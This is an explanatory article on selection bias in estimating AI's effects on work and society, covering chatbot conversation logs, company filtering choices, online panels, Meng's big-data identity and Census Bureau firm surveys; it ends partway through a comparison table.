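# Selection bias in measuring AI's effects on society from usage logs and digital-sector data

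## Who is in the data, and why large samples can mislead

Much of the research on how artificial intelligence (AI) affects work and society relies on records that digital services produce as a by-product, such as chatbot conversation logs, job postings on freelance websites, records of activity at software firms, and payroll files from private processors. These records are plentiful, cheap and quick to arrive, but they come from people and firms that already do much of their business on a computer. Those people may differ from everyone else in the things researchers want to measure. When Anthropic (2026), the company that makes the chatbot Claude, surveyed its users in the spring of 2026, roughly 30% of respondents worked in computing and mathematical occupations, which make up 4% of employment in the United States.

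Whether an unrepresentative sample is a problem depends on the claim. Anthropic warns that its survey does not represent the general population, but it can still use the survey to learn what its regular customers think. The same answers would be an unreliable basis for estimating how many American workers fear for their jobs, because programmers' fears may differ from those of cooks.

In statistics, the target population is the whole group a claim is about, such as all workers in a country. The sampling frame is the list or system from which the people or records in a dataset come, such as a register of addresses or a company's user accounts. Selection bias is the error that arises when the chance of being in the data is related to what the researcher is measuring. A log that missed half the workforce at random would still give a fair picture, but if the missing workers are mostly waiters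 and lorry drivers, who use AI less than programmers do, an average over the log will overstate AI use.

Researchers can disagree about which population a sample should represent. *From Information to Delegation* (2026) used chat histories from paid volunteers to study how people in the US and India ask chatbots about money. In its US sample, 58.2% were aged 18 to 34, compared with 29.0% of American adults. The authors reply that a better comparison is with active chatbot users, who are younger than average. That is a fair defence of a claim about how chatbot users handle money, but not of a claim about Americans in general.

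The usual correction is reweighting, which gives under-represented groups more weight so that the sample's make-up matches the target population's. If waiters are under-represented, for example, each waiter in the data counts several times. The method assumes that waiters in the data resemble waiters outside it, but a waiter who talks to a chatbot every day may not be typical.

### Selection into the data and selection into use

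Selection into the data concerns whom a dataset includes, while selection into use concerns why people who use AI differ from people who don't. Selection into use would remain even if the dataset included everybody. Suppose a government register reliably records every worker's pay and whether they use AI, and that users earn 20% more than non-users. AI may have raised their pay, or better-paid workers may have taken it up first, and the register alone isn't enough to tell which.

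There is good evidence that AI users differ from non-users in ways that standard demographic questions barely capture. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, surveyed a sample designed to represent American adults aged 18 to 64. They showed workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which ones they performed and which they did with the help of generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or other content on request. The task accounts for only about 11% of the variation in use. Adding age, sex, race and education raises that to 13%, and allowing each worker a personal tendency to use AI, constant across tasks, raises it to 44%. Some workers, then, use AI for whatever they happen to be doing. Comparing users with non-users in the same job therefore partly compares people with different temperaments, skills or employers. Reweighting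 a sample by age and education can do little to correct this, because the tendency to use AI is only weakly related to either.

Bick and colleagues found that workers who had already been using AI six months earlier used it for 0.4 more tasks than newer users did, where the average worker reported performing 4.7 tasks. The earlier users may have learned new uses through practice, or the keenest people may have started first. To separate these explanations, the researchers looked at how common AI use was among other people who did the rest of a worker's tasks, which the worker's own enthusiasm does not determine. Workers whose other tasks were well suited to AI were also more likely to use it for the task in question, by a margin close to that in the simple comparison. This suggests that keenness explains only a modest part of the pattern. However, the method assumes that keen workers do not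 move towards tasks suited to AI within their broad occupation. When the researchers compared only people in narrowly defined occupations, too little variation remained for the method to work well.

Claims about AI at work also tend to confuse who uses it, which tasks it is used for and what effects it has. Bick and colleagues connect these in a simple model. For each task, they multiply the task's share of all work by the adoption rate (the share of workers doing the task who use AI for it) and by the gain in output when they do. They then add up the results for all tasks to get the gain for the economy. For example, if a task fills 10% of working time, and 30% of the workers doing it use AI and get 20% more done, AI use in that task adds 0.6% to output.

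Conversation logs mainly show which tasks people use AI for. They cannot give an adoption rate, because they leave out non-users. They are even weaker evidence of causal effects, because estimating those requires some idea of what would have happened without AI. Yin and Ogut (2026) argue in *Who Uses AI?* that logs capture how AI helps its users much better than they capture how it replaces workers. For example, a translator whose clients have switched to a chatbot may never use one, and so may not appear in the logs.

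### Meng's identity

A very large dataset offers less protection against selection bias than most people expect. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, showed why by splitting the error of a sample average into three factors:

error of the sample mean = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here ρ is the correlation, across the whole population, between being in the data and having the trait in question, f is the fraction of the population in the data, and σ is the trait's standard deviation, a measure of how much people differ in it. Meng calls the three factors data quality, data quantity and problem difficulty.

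The formula above follows from marking everyone in the data 1 and everyone else 0, so that the average mark is f. The sample mean minus the population mean then equals the covariance between the marks and the trait, divided by f. A covariance is a correlation times two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of the marks is √(f(1 − f)), so dividing by f gives the formula. Because this is only algebra, it holds for any dataset, however it was collected, as long as the values are accurate. Nobody can calculate ρ from the sample alone, because everyone in it has a 1. Calculating ρ also requires a reliable outside figure for the whole population.

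Take a log of 1 million records from a workforce of 160 million, and suppose for simplicity that each record comes from a different worker, which is not true of real logs. Then f is 1/160, and the second factor is √159, or about 12.6. Suppose that 40% of workers have the trait. Its standard deviation is √(0.4 × 0.6), about 0.49. With a correlation of 0.005, the error is

0.005 × 12.6 × 0.49 ≈ 0.031,

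or about 3 percentage points. The log would put the share at 43% when the truth is 40%. A simple random sample of about 250 workers would typically miss by as much. An analyst who applied the textbook formula to the million records, however, would report a margin of error of a tenth of a point.

A correlation of 0.005 reflects a small difference in headcounts, with about 67 of every 10,000 workers with the trait in the log, compared with 59 of every 10,000 without it. Meng estimated a correlation of -0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it to a large survey before the 2016 US election. At that value, the answers of 2.3 million voters are only as informative as a random sample of about 400. Samples of chatbot users can be much less representative. If 30% of a million-person sample of the same workforce had computing jobs when the true share was 4%, the correlation would be about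 0.1, which is 20 times as large.

More records don't remove the bias if they come from the same mix of people. If the log in the example grew to 10 million workers, with the same tilt towards those who have the trait, the estimate would stay at 43%. The second factor in the formula would shrink, but the correlation would rise from 0.005 to about 0.016 and cancel the gain. Yin and Ogut make this point about AI platforms, where extra conversations measure the platform's users more precisely but don't change which population those users represent. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox, "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves," because the reported margin of error keeps shrinking around the wrong number.

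Reweighting affects two factors in the identity. Good weights reduce the correlation, but weights that vary a lot from person to person increase the second factor, so poorly chosen weights can make the estimate worse. To match the quality of a random sample from 160 million workers, the weights would have to reduce the correlation to around 0.00008. Weights based on a handful of demographic variables are very unlikely to do that, though they may still remove a good part of the error.

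Coverage does help once it is nearly complete. Meng compares a survey that approaches 1% of a population and gets answers from 60% of those people with an administrative dataset, such as a government's wage records, that covers 80% of the population. The administrative data are more accurate unless the correlation between being included and the value being measured is more than about 26 times as large as in the survey. At 50% coverage, that threshold drops to about 13 times, and Meng would no longer be confident in the larger source.

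### The vaccination surveys of 2021

In most applications nobody knows the true answer, so the error goes undetected. COVID-19 vaccination in the United States was an exception, because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counted the doses. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, *Nature*, 2021) compared that count with three online surveys of American adults that used very different sampling frames.

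| Survey | Sampling frame | Typical size | Error in May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | Active Facebook users | 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | Households whose mobile number or email the Census Bureau held | 75,000 every two weeks | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | Panel recruited by post from a list of addresses | 1,000 a wave | 4 points |

The smallest survey was by far the most accurate. Its organisers gave internet access and tablets to panel members who had none at home, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the CDC's figure in 10 of 11 waves. In April 2021 the Facebook survey collected a quarter of a million answers a week, but its estimates were only as accurate as those from a random sample of fewer than 10 people.

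Missing weights explain part of the failure. The Facebook survey did not weight on education or race, and people without a college degree, who were less likely to be vaccinated, remained under-represented by nearly 20 points. The Household Pulse weighted on both but still overestimated vaccine uptake by more than ten points in late May. Analysts could not rely on trends either, because the bias was not constant. Both large surveys were only a few points off in January, and their errors grew each month. The same problem could affect anyone who tracks the growth of AI use through a sample whose make-up is changing. Those estimates are also harder to check, because no agency counts AI users the way the CDC counts vaccine doses.

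### From everyone to the records kept for analysis

Conversation logs from one AI provider exclude people at several steps. Some people are not online, some who are online do not use AI, some AI users use only other providers, and some of the provider's records are not kept for analysis. A claim about a broader group, such as all AI users, that is based on these logs has to correct for every exclusion in between.

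Many surveys sample only people who are online. This excludes few people in the United States, where about 5% of the Ipsos panel lacked home internet. Bick and colleagues, for example, recruit from an online panel, but their figures for ChatGPT use come close to those of a survey that sampled postal addresses and included people without internet access.

Narrowing the sample to AI users excludes many more people. Pew Research Center (2026) found that about half of American adults use AI chatbots, and roughly one in four do so daily. Bick and colleagues estimated that 62% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI for any purpose in May 2026, and that 45% of workers in that age group used it for their jobs. A log of work-related chats would therefore leave out more than half of American workers even if it covered every AI provider.

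Even the largest provider's users are not representative of all AI users. More than 1 billion people use ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), which collected the full chat histories of 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, cautions that its data omit people who reach AI mainly through WhatsApp, a search engine or Google's Gemini.

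The provider then decides which records to analyse. The dataset behind OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers only messages from personal accounts. It leaves out company accounts and the coding tool Codex, so OpenAI says it probably understates business and technical use. The unit of analysis often changes from people to messages at this step too, which gives heavy users more weight. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start, which tilts any sample of messages towards established users. Its *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reports that users under 35 sent the largest share of messages in the first quarter of 2026, so young people also weigh heavily in these samples. Anthropic kept people as the unit when it linked its survey answers to usage records, but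 it dropped anyone with fewer than five sessions in the period to reduce noise. That left about 9,700 respondents and excluded occasional users, who are probably the most like non-users.

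## How AI companies collect and filter conversation logs

A conversation log is a provider's record of exchanges with its AI system. Outsiders rarely see the exchanges themselves, only totals by category, which are shaped by several of the company's decisions. When an accountant asks a chatbot to reword a letter to a client, whether the request counts towards a published figure depends on the product and type of account used, the date, and the label that another AI model later gives the text. The company may also withhold a category if too few people made similar requests.

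Four companies have published enough about these decisions to compare them. Anthropic's Economic Index report series began with *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI* (2025). *How People Use ChatGPT* (September 2025) describes the method OpenAI's researchers used. It is a different paper from the 2026 four-country study of the same title mentioned earlier. OpenAI now updates similar figures on its Signals pages. *Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) covers Microsoft's Copilot chatbot, and *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026) covers Google's Gemini products.

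### Accounts, users and dates

Most of these datasets leave out conversations on chatbot accounts that an employer pays for. OpenAI's 2025 paper covers the Free, Plus and Pro plans, which individuals take out for themselves, but not the Business, Enterprise and Education plans. Signals adds the Go plan but has the same limit. Tomlinson and colleagues used the free consumer version of Copilot, not the separate version for companies, which millions of people in more than a million firms use every week, according to *AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Google's ATLAS leaves out Workspace, the company's office software, and Iscenko and colleagues warn that professional use may be under-represented.

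These gaps probably understate work use, and they can also distort trends. OpenAI's researchers estimated that the non-work share of ChatGPT messages rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% in June 2025, and they attribute this mainly to changing habits among existing users rather than the arrival of new ones. But an existing user whose employer bought a business account that year would have produced the same pattern, because their work messages would have left the sample while their personal messages stayed. Such account switches can't explain the whole shift, since work messages on personal accounts more than tripled over the year, but consumer data alone can't show how much of it they do explain.

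Software can also send requests directly to a model through an application programming interface (API). A firm that sorts thousands of job applications this way may never use a chat window. OpenAI's consumer figures exclude this traffic, and Google includes only requests made through the unpaid version of its API. Anthropic covers more API traffic. For its September 2025 report, it sampled a million conversations from Free and Pro accounts and a million API records representing about half of its API traffic, according to The Decoder's *New data from OpenAI and Anthropic show how people actually use ChatGPT*.

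OpenAI then narrows the remaining personal accounts in its 2025 sample by excluding users who gave their age as under 18, users who opted out of having their messages used for training, logged-out users, deleted conversations, and accounts that users closed or OpenAI banned. People could use ChatGPT without logging in from April 2024, but their messages entered the research data only in March 2025, so including them would have created a break in the series.

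These exclusions probably push the results in different directions. Leaving out teenagers reduces the amount of homework in the sample. People who opt out of training may be handling confidential documents, in which case the sample understates professional use, while people who delete chats may be hiding something personal. The exclusions also affect OpenAI's totals for work and non-work messages. The company counts every message on its consumer plans, about 2.6 billion a day in June 2025, but it uses the filtered sample to split that count, which assumes that excluded users resemble included ones. If excluded users sent 20% of all messages, and 40% of theirs concerned work, the true work share would be about 30% rather than 27%. That error is small, but the 20% and 40% are hypothetical, because OpenAI doesn't publish the real figures.

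| Source | What it samples | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| *How People Use ChatGPT* | About 1.1 million conversations on Free, Plus and Pro accounts, May 2024 to mid-2025 | Company and education accounts, API, under-18s, logged-out users, opt-outs, deleted chats, closed or banned accounts |
| OpenAI's Signals | Messages on Free, Go, Plus and Pro accounts, July 2024 to September 2026 | Company accounts, the coding tool Codex |
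| Anthropic's Economic Index, September 2025 | 1 million Free and Pro conversations from one week, 1 million API records | Other Claude.ai accounts, about half of API traffic |
| Tomlinson and colleagues | About 100,000 US conversations with consumer Copilot, January to September 2024 | Company accounts, other countries |
| Iscenko and colleagues | 14.7 million interactions with the Gemini app, AI Mode in Google Search and the unpaid API, 6 to 19 April 2026 | Paid API, Workspace, AI Overviews, Translate, the coding tool Antigravity |

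Some published breakdowns exclude more users. The Signals age charts cover only people who told OpenAI their age. OpenAI doesn't ask about gender, so it guesses it from first names and leaves out users whose names are not typically masculine or feminine.

The dates a company samples also affect its results. Anthropic's earlier reports each drew on a seven-day sample, but by June 2026 the company was sampling conversations every day. It found that personal use rose from around 35% of chats on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, and that tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. Google collected its ATLAS data between 6 and 19 April, and found that conversations about government services and civic obligations were over-represented almost twentyfold relative to the time Americans spend on them. If Google's classifier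 put tax questions in that group, some of the excess is seasonal.

### From text to category

A language model usually classifies each sampled conversation by topic. At OpenAI, one program removes names and other personal details, and others then label a single message from each conversation, using some of the earlier messages as context. No researcher reads the text. The labels record whether the message is for paid work, its topic, and whether the user is asking for information, requesting a task or expressing a feeling.

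Most studies also match conversations to O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and their tasks, but at different stages. Anthropic's first paper screened out conversations that seemed unrelated to any occupational task. The screen was loose, since 23% of the conversations that passed it were still not for work, although most of these resembled something people do in some job. Tomlinson and colleagues applied no separate work filter. Their model summarised what the user wanted and what Copilot did, ranked 332 broad work activities by similarity to each summary, and then labelled each activity as a match or not. A typical conversation matched about three activities on the user's side and six on Copilot's.

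Google's researchers first separate work from other use, then summarise each conversation, group similar summaries into clusters, and match the clusters to occupations and tasks. The accountant's letter would therefore be grouped with similar letters before it was labelled. All these methods misclassify some conversations, and they identify a task, not the user's occupation.

Differences in how companies collect and filter logs help explain why they report such different shares of work use. Work made up 14% of the conversations in ATLAS, 27% of ChatGPT messages in June 2025, and 46% of consumer Claude conversations in Anthropic's January 2026 report. The products attract different people, but the figures also differ in their dates, their definitions, and whether they count conversations or messages, so the gaps between them are weak evidence of how the users differ.

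A rough adjustment is possible for coding. OpenAI's researchers found that 4.2% of ChatGPT messages concerned programming, compared with 33% of work-related Claude conversations. They attributed the gap partly to the two companies' different users and partly to Anthropic's screening for work-related conversations. Even if every programming message on ChatGPT had been for work, programming would have made up only about 15% of work messages at the June 2025 work share. The different denominators therefore account for a large part of the gap, but programming's share of work use is still at least twice as high on Claude as on ChatGPT.

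Companies also remove or ignore small categories. Google discards any cluster with fewer than 10 users. When OpenAI linked messages to data on people's jobs and education, it reported results only for groups of at least 100 users, according to the United Nations University's summary, *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. These rules protect privacy, but they are most likely to exclude rare uses and small occupations. Iscenko and colleagues found no AI use in nearly a third of heavily physical occupations. Some workers in those occupations may never use Gemini for their jobs, while others may use it in ways too varied to form a cluster of 10 users.

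Tomlinson and colleagues set a threshold for a different reason. They treat AI as relevant to any work activity that makes up at least 0.05% of usage, or about 50 conversations' worth in a sample of 100,000. Above the threshold, an activity's popularity doesn't affect whether it counts, so an unrepresentative sample distorts the results less. For example, it hardly matters if Copilot's users write twice as many emails as other people. But the threshold doesn't help much when an activity is rare in the sample because the people who do it are missing. A task that appears mainly on company accounts can fall below the threshold and count as one for which AI has no use.

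The ATLAS finding on pay depends on several of these steps. Weighted by Gemini conversations, the median salary of the occupations observed was around $83,000, roughly $20,000 above the national median. This figure describes the occupations whose tasks resemble the conversations, since Google did not observe what its users earned, so a shop assistant's question about an employment contract may be classified as a lawyer's task. Company accounts, which ATLAS omits, probably belong mostly to office workers, so including them might well raise the figure.

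### From chats to agent sessions

A conversation used to be a fairly natural unit to count, because one person and one chatbot took turns until the person had an answer. It is less so now that agents carry out long tasks with little supervision. Anthropic changed its methods in June 2026 because chat transcripts no longer captured how people used its models, given the growth of its coding agent Claude Code and a second agent, Cowork.

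The median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat and Cowork, while the median Claude Code session that produced one contained a single human prompt. If two writers each produced ten posts at these medians, one in chat and the other in Claude Code, with a separate session for every post, each would account for half of the sessions. The Claude Code user would account for only 10 of the 140 messages that people typed, or 7%. If that user instead asked for all ten posts in one session, they would account for one session in 11 and fewer than 1% of the messages. The output is the same in each case, but counting messages gives very little weight to the more heavily automated work.

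Another option is to count tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. Among work-related conversations, building an app used more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, while a typical explanation used about a fifth as many. A token count would therefore give one app the weight of at least 15 explanations. But tokens measure computing, which is only loosely related to the value of work. Pharmacists earn about three times as much as statistical assistants, for example, but conversations matched to pharmacists' tasks used about a twentieth as many tokens as those matched to statistical assistants' tasks.

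Including agents in a log also changes how much people appear to delegate to AI. Anthropic's classifier rated Claude's autonomy in making decisions from 1 to 5, and Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher on average than chat and Cowork. About two-thirds of that difference arose because people delegated more when doing the same kind of task. The gap also remained when Anthropic compared sessions that used the same model. A dataset that leaves out agents will therefore tend to overstate how much control people keep across all AI use. It may also show false trends. For example, when programmers move from ChatGPT to Codex, which the Signals data excludes, coding appears to decline.

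The best unit to count depends on the question. Counting people is best for estimating how many people use AI for a task, but it takes some care even when a company holds all the records. OpenAI's researchers drew two samples from the same group of about 130,000 users. One weighted people in proportion to how much they used ChatGPT, so it describes the service's traffic. The other included no more than six messages from each person, so it comes closer to describing the users.

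### The AI Observatory

Outsiders can't check most of these choices, because the companies hold the records. The AI Observatory is an attempt to get round this. *We still don't know how people are really using AI* (Guo 2026, *MIT Technology Review*) reports that Anka Reuel of Stanford, recent MIT graduate Shayne Longpre and their colleagues pooled seven existing datasets of conversations collected with users' consent. The combined data covers 24,521 conversations from 2023 to 2025, with about 5,000 users and 52 models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. The project's paper, *The AI Observatory: A Public Measure of Real-World AI Use*, was under review in August 2026. The team has released its labels for the conversations but not the raw text.

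MINT Research's *Institutions and Political Economy* (2026) reports that Anthropic's work-focused method would drop 48% of the conversations in this collection. Health and relationship material appeared in 44.2% of the dropped conversations, compared with 31.2% of those it would keep. Harassment and hate appeared in 27.5%, compared with 5.7%, and sexual content in 16.7%, compared with 2.4%.

Dropping these conversations is reasonable for Anthropic's original purpose, because a chat about a break-up adds little to an estimate of which job tasks people do with AI. The filter causes selection bias when readers take the results to describe AI use in general, especially its risks, because personal and abusive conversations are the most likely to be missing. Anthropic's later reports are less open to this criticism, since they publish the shares of consumer conversations that are for work, personal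 use and coursework.

The 48% figure is weak evidence of how much Anthropic drops from its own logs, because it depends on both the filter and the mix of conversations in the Observatory, which come from an unusual group of people. Two of the seven sources, ShareGPT and a set of shared Grok chats, consist of conversations that users chose to share. Two others, Chatbot Arena and LMSYS-Chat-1M, draw on websites where visitors try out and compare models, and some visitors go there to provoke the models. People may also hold back their most private conversations, so the Observatory could overstate some sensitive uses and understate others.

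Differences between models are especially hard to interpret. The Observatory's users used Anthropic's models more for coding, Gemini for social interaction and role-play, ChatGPT for homework, and Grok for news and politics. But if users made many of the Grok chats public, political arguments may be over-represented because people like to share them. Paying volunteers for their full histories, as *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) did with 2,626 Americans, is a more controlled approach, although paid volunteers are also a selected group.

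The Observatory is still useful for the narrower purpose of testing how filters change the results, because it applies one set of labels to every provider's conversations. Researchers can't do this with separate company reports.

### WildChat and its users

WildChat, one of the Observatory's seven sources, is the dataset researchers most often use in place of company logs. Zhao and colleagues, who released it in 2024, offered free access to OpenAI's models in return for permission to record the chats. The original version has 1,039,785 transcripts from April 2023 to May 2024. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) describes it as covering the full range of how people use AI.

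Researchers who later used the data filtered it further. A larger version contains 4.8 million conversations, of which about a third were toxic. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) started with the 3.2 million non-toxic conversations and removed duplicates, conversations already in the first version and those not in English, which left 1,016,665. It then dropped conversations whose opening words recurred often, which removed about three-quarters of the rest and left 247,830. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) excluded every conversation that mentioned four characters from the video game *Doki Doki Literature Club*, to remove the requests of one prolific user.

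A few heavy users can dominate a total and also create trends. The Observatory's researchers found that WildChat conversations grew longer and contained more small talk between 2023 and 2025, which they interpret as a rise in companionship use. They may be right, but a change in who was using the free service, or in what a few heavy users were doing with it, could produce the same pattern.

### The pilot with outside researchers

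In the spring of 2026, Anthropic let three outside groups design studies of its logs, an arrangement it described that August in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026). The groups came from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each asked its own questions about roughly 250,000 conversations from Claude.ai or Claude Code. Anthropic could review the findings for user privacy, accuracy, confidential information and anything that might help people break its usage rules, but it otherwise had no say in what the researchers published.

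The researchers wrote questions, such as what kind of advice a person was seeking. Claude answered them for every conversation, and Anthropic's software grouped the answers into categories. The researchers received the categories and the percentage of conversations in each, but never saw the conversations themselves. Anthropic altered or withheld categories that described how users got around its safeguards. These changes affected fewer than 5% of categories and conversations in each study, and Anthropic told the researchers which categories it had changed and why.

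This arrangement makes a badly worded question hard to detect, because nobody can compare the answers with the text. To address this, Anthropic's own staff revise their questions many times over several weeks. The outside groups would have needed another privacy review for each revision, so they tested their questions on WildChat, where they could read the conversations. Anthropic reports that some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on real Claude traffic, because WildChat contains more casual and creative use. A model that labels one group's conversations accurately may not do so for another's, so selection bias in the test data can cause measurement error in the final study.

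The Stanford study *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows how limited such testing can be. The researchers first checked each question against ten WildChat conversations they had labelled by hand, and Claude's answers matched their labels 56% of the time. They rewrote the instructions until Claude matched the labels on all ten, then ran the questions on another 10,000 WildChat conversations to see whether the answers varied enough to be useful. Ten correct answers on new conversations would still be consistent with an error rate of about a quarter, and this result is weaker evidence because the same ten conversations had guided the rewriting.

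One of the study's main findings also depends on which conversations are counted. Shao and colleagues report that 56% of the conversations they could assess involved consequential or high-stakes tasks, such as legal or financial work that is hard to undo. But 34% of all conversations had no task to assess, and including them lowers the share to about 37%. Anthropic's summary that over half of Claude conversations involved consequential tasks is therefore too broad.

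Shao and colleagues also found that people led the work in 72% of conversations, and concluded that the workforce is, on the whole, actively engaging with AI and not passively deferring to it. Their sample came from Free, Pro and Max accounts between 25 April and 9 May 2026. It excluded Claude Code and Cowork, which left out the long agent sessions in which people delegate the most work.

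## What surveys of workers and firms count

Unlike conversation logs, surveys can count people who never use AI. Researchers start with a list of people or firms and ask everyone who responds the same question, so the data include those who answer "no". A survey of 1,000 nurses gives the profession's adoption rate directly if the nurses who respond resemble those who don't and report their habits accurately. American surveys meet these conditions to different degrees and define AI use differently, which is why estimates of the share of firms using AI in 2025 range from 9% to 78%.

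### The Real-Time Population Survey

The adoption rates that Bick and colleagues report come from the Real-Time Population Survey, a national online survey that began in 2020 and has covered generative AI since August 2024. About 5,000 Americans aged 18 to 64 complete it each quarter. Qualtrics, a commercial survey company, recruits them from a panel of about 15 million people who chose to join. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI + Generative AI in the Labor Market* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2025) gives the cost of a valid response as $5.50, of which the participant receives $1.65 to $2.75.

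People who fill in questionnaires for about $2 are not a random sample of the country, and the researchers correct for this in two stages. Qualtrics first targets its invitations so that respondents roughly match the population by sex, age, race, education, marital status, income and region. The researchers then reweight the answers to match the Current Population Survey (CPS), the government's monthly survey of more than 65,000 households. Their method, known as raking, adjusts the weights to match one characteristic at a time, such as sex, then age, then education, and repeats the cycle until all of them match. The targets include employment and occupation.

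A sample can match all its targets and still be unusual in other ways, so the researchers also compared theirs with government surveys on things they had not targeted when recruiting, such as hours worked, earnings, industry, time with the current employer and working from home. They found close agreement. Even before weighting, the share of workers in each broad occupational group correlated at 0.85 with the share in the CPS. These comparisons would have exposed a panel of mostly well-paid office workers, but might not detect that panel members are unusually comfortable with new software. The researchers name selection on unobserved traits as the key concern. Their most direct check is the match with the address-based survey of ChatGPT use mentioned earlier, but the surveys in that comparison date from 2024. The errors in the big vaccination surveys grew within months, so a good match in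 2024 is only moderate reassurance about 2026.

Bick and colleagues report that the overall adoption rate of generative AI rose from 45% in August 2024 to 62% in May 2026. In May 2026, the rate was 55% for use outside work and 45% among workers for use in their jobs. These figures count any use, however slight. In November 2025, 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs by this measure, while 35% had done so in the previous week and 12% had done so daily.

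Bick and colleagues describe AI adoption across occupations as "widespread but shallow". Weighted by employment, over 80% of occupations have adoption rates above 20%, but in about 60%, fewer than half of workers use AI. Adoption ranges from 5% among animal caretakers and 8% among receptionists to 79% among software developers and 87% among computer research scientists. Using AI for any single task is less common. The highest rate is 61%, for reading documents to gather technical information, and fewer than 3% of tasks exceed 50%. The four survey waves include 13,920 employed respondents, but some detailed occupations have as few as 20. At an adoption rate of 50%, a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 22 percentage points, so small differences in rank between occupations mean little.

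Most occupations, then, include many non-users, whom logs leave out. The survey's task shares also differ considerably from those in the chat logs.

*The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (2026), by Hartley, Jolevski and their co-authors, provides a partial check. It reports a survey of 25,146 people in six waves between December 2024 and March 2026, which used a panel from another company, Dynata, and repeated several of the same questions word for word. The survey put adoption at work in the mid-to-high 30s percent at the end of 2025, fairly close to the 41% above. But it found that adoption levelled off in the second half of 2025, while the Real-Time Population Survey recorded its fastest growth in work use in the quarter to November. Both surveys rely on commercial online panels, so comparing them would not reveal a bias that such panels share.

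The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports that 55% of workers in the Bureau's March 2026 household survey had used AI on the job for at least one of 11 listed tasks. However, 30% of those users had not done so in the previous week, so about 39% of all workers had. That is only a few points above the 35% that the Real-Time Population Survey found four months earlier, and the Bureau's definition is broader, since it includes machine learning and voice recognition. Much of the gap between 55% and 35% therefore comes from the period each figure covers.

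### The Census Bureau's survey of firms

The main official count of firms is the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which the Census Bureau runs every two weeks. It samples from the Bureau's list of American nonfarm businesses with employees, so it leaves out self-employed people who work alone. The Bureau divides a sample of about 1.2 million firms into six panels and contacts each panel once every 12 weeks for a year.

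Most firms don't reply. *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* (Goldschlag) puts the response rate at 10 to 15%. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analyses a longer set of AI questions that the Bureau added between November 2025 and February 2026. About 117,000 businesses answered them, a response rate of around 10%.

Non-response on this scale can cause selection bias even when the sampling frame is nearly complete. If 18% of the sampled firms use AI, and 13% of those firms return the form compared with 9% of the others, the survey's estimate of adoption would be 24%. Such a gap might arise because well-organised firms are better at both using AI and returning forms. Weighting by size and industry would not help if well-organised firms were more likely to reply within every size and industry group. The bias could also run the other way, if the firms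 using AI are growing fast and are too busy to reply.

The wording of the question has had a large effect on the measured adoption rate. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services". The Economic Innovation Group, a policy research organisation, points out that this excluded uses such as making marketing materials, organising tax information and brainstorming product ideas. On 17 November the Bureau started asking about AI "in any of its business functions". The adoption rate was 10% in September under the old question and 17% under the new one.

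The change in wording affected some industries much more than others. Allen (2026) calculated in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* that the rate rose by 10.6 points in professional services, or 47%, and by 7.5 points in manufacturing, or 159%. By these figures, professional services firms were nearly five times as likely as manufacturers to report AI use under the old wording, and less than three times as likely under the new one. Many manufacturers apparently used AI in the office but not on the factory floor.

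The new wording also ended the old series, so nobody can measure growth across the change. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* supports the broader question, but reports that a Census economist opposed it for this reason. In September 2025, a chart of the old series seemed to show AI use falling at large companies, as Willison (2026) recalls in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*. Under the new wording, the rate of AI use among firms with at least 250 employees rose from about 30% in February 2026 to about 41% in October. The two series don't overlap, so the later rise can't show whether the earlier fall was real.

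Adoption across all firms reached 24.6% in the two weeks from 21 September to 4 October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which charts the Bureau's data. The Bureau then changed the question again because of an executive order. Since 19 October it has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that the term replaces artificial intelligence. It also replaced the examples, which had mostly been technologies such as machine learning and voice recognition, with uses such as marketing, coding and customer service. The new examples may help some owners recognise that they use AI, while the new term may lead others to report that they don't. Because the Bureau made both changes at once, it will be hard to tell which one caused any jump or drop in reported adoption.

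### From 9% to 78%

The lowest estimate for 2025 in Goldschlag's comparison is the Census Bureau's average under its old wording. The highest comes from the Survey of Business Uncertainty, in which the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta questions senior executives. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) combines that survey's answers with those of executives in Britain, Germany and Australia. Ramp, which provides expense-management software to businesses, bases its estimate on its clients' payments instead of a questionnaire.

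| Estimate for 2025 | Who answers | What counts as use | How firms count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9%, year's average | Whoever completes the Census form | AI in producing goods or services, past two weeks | Equally |
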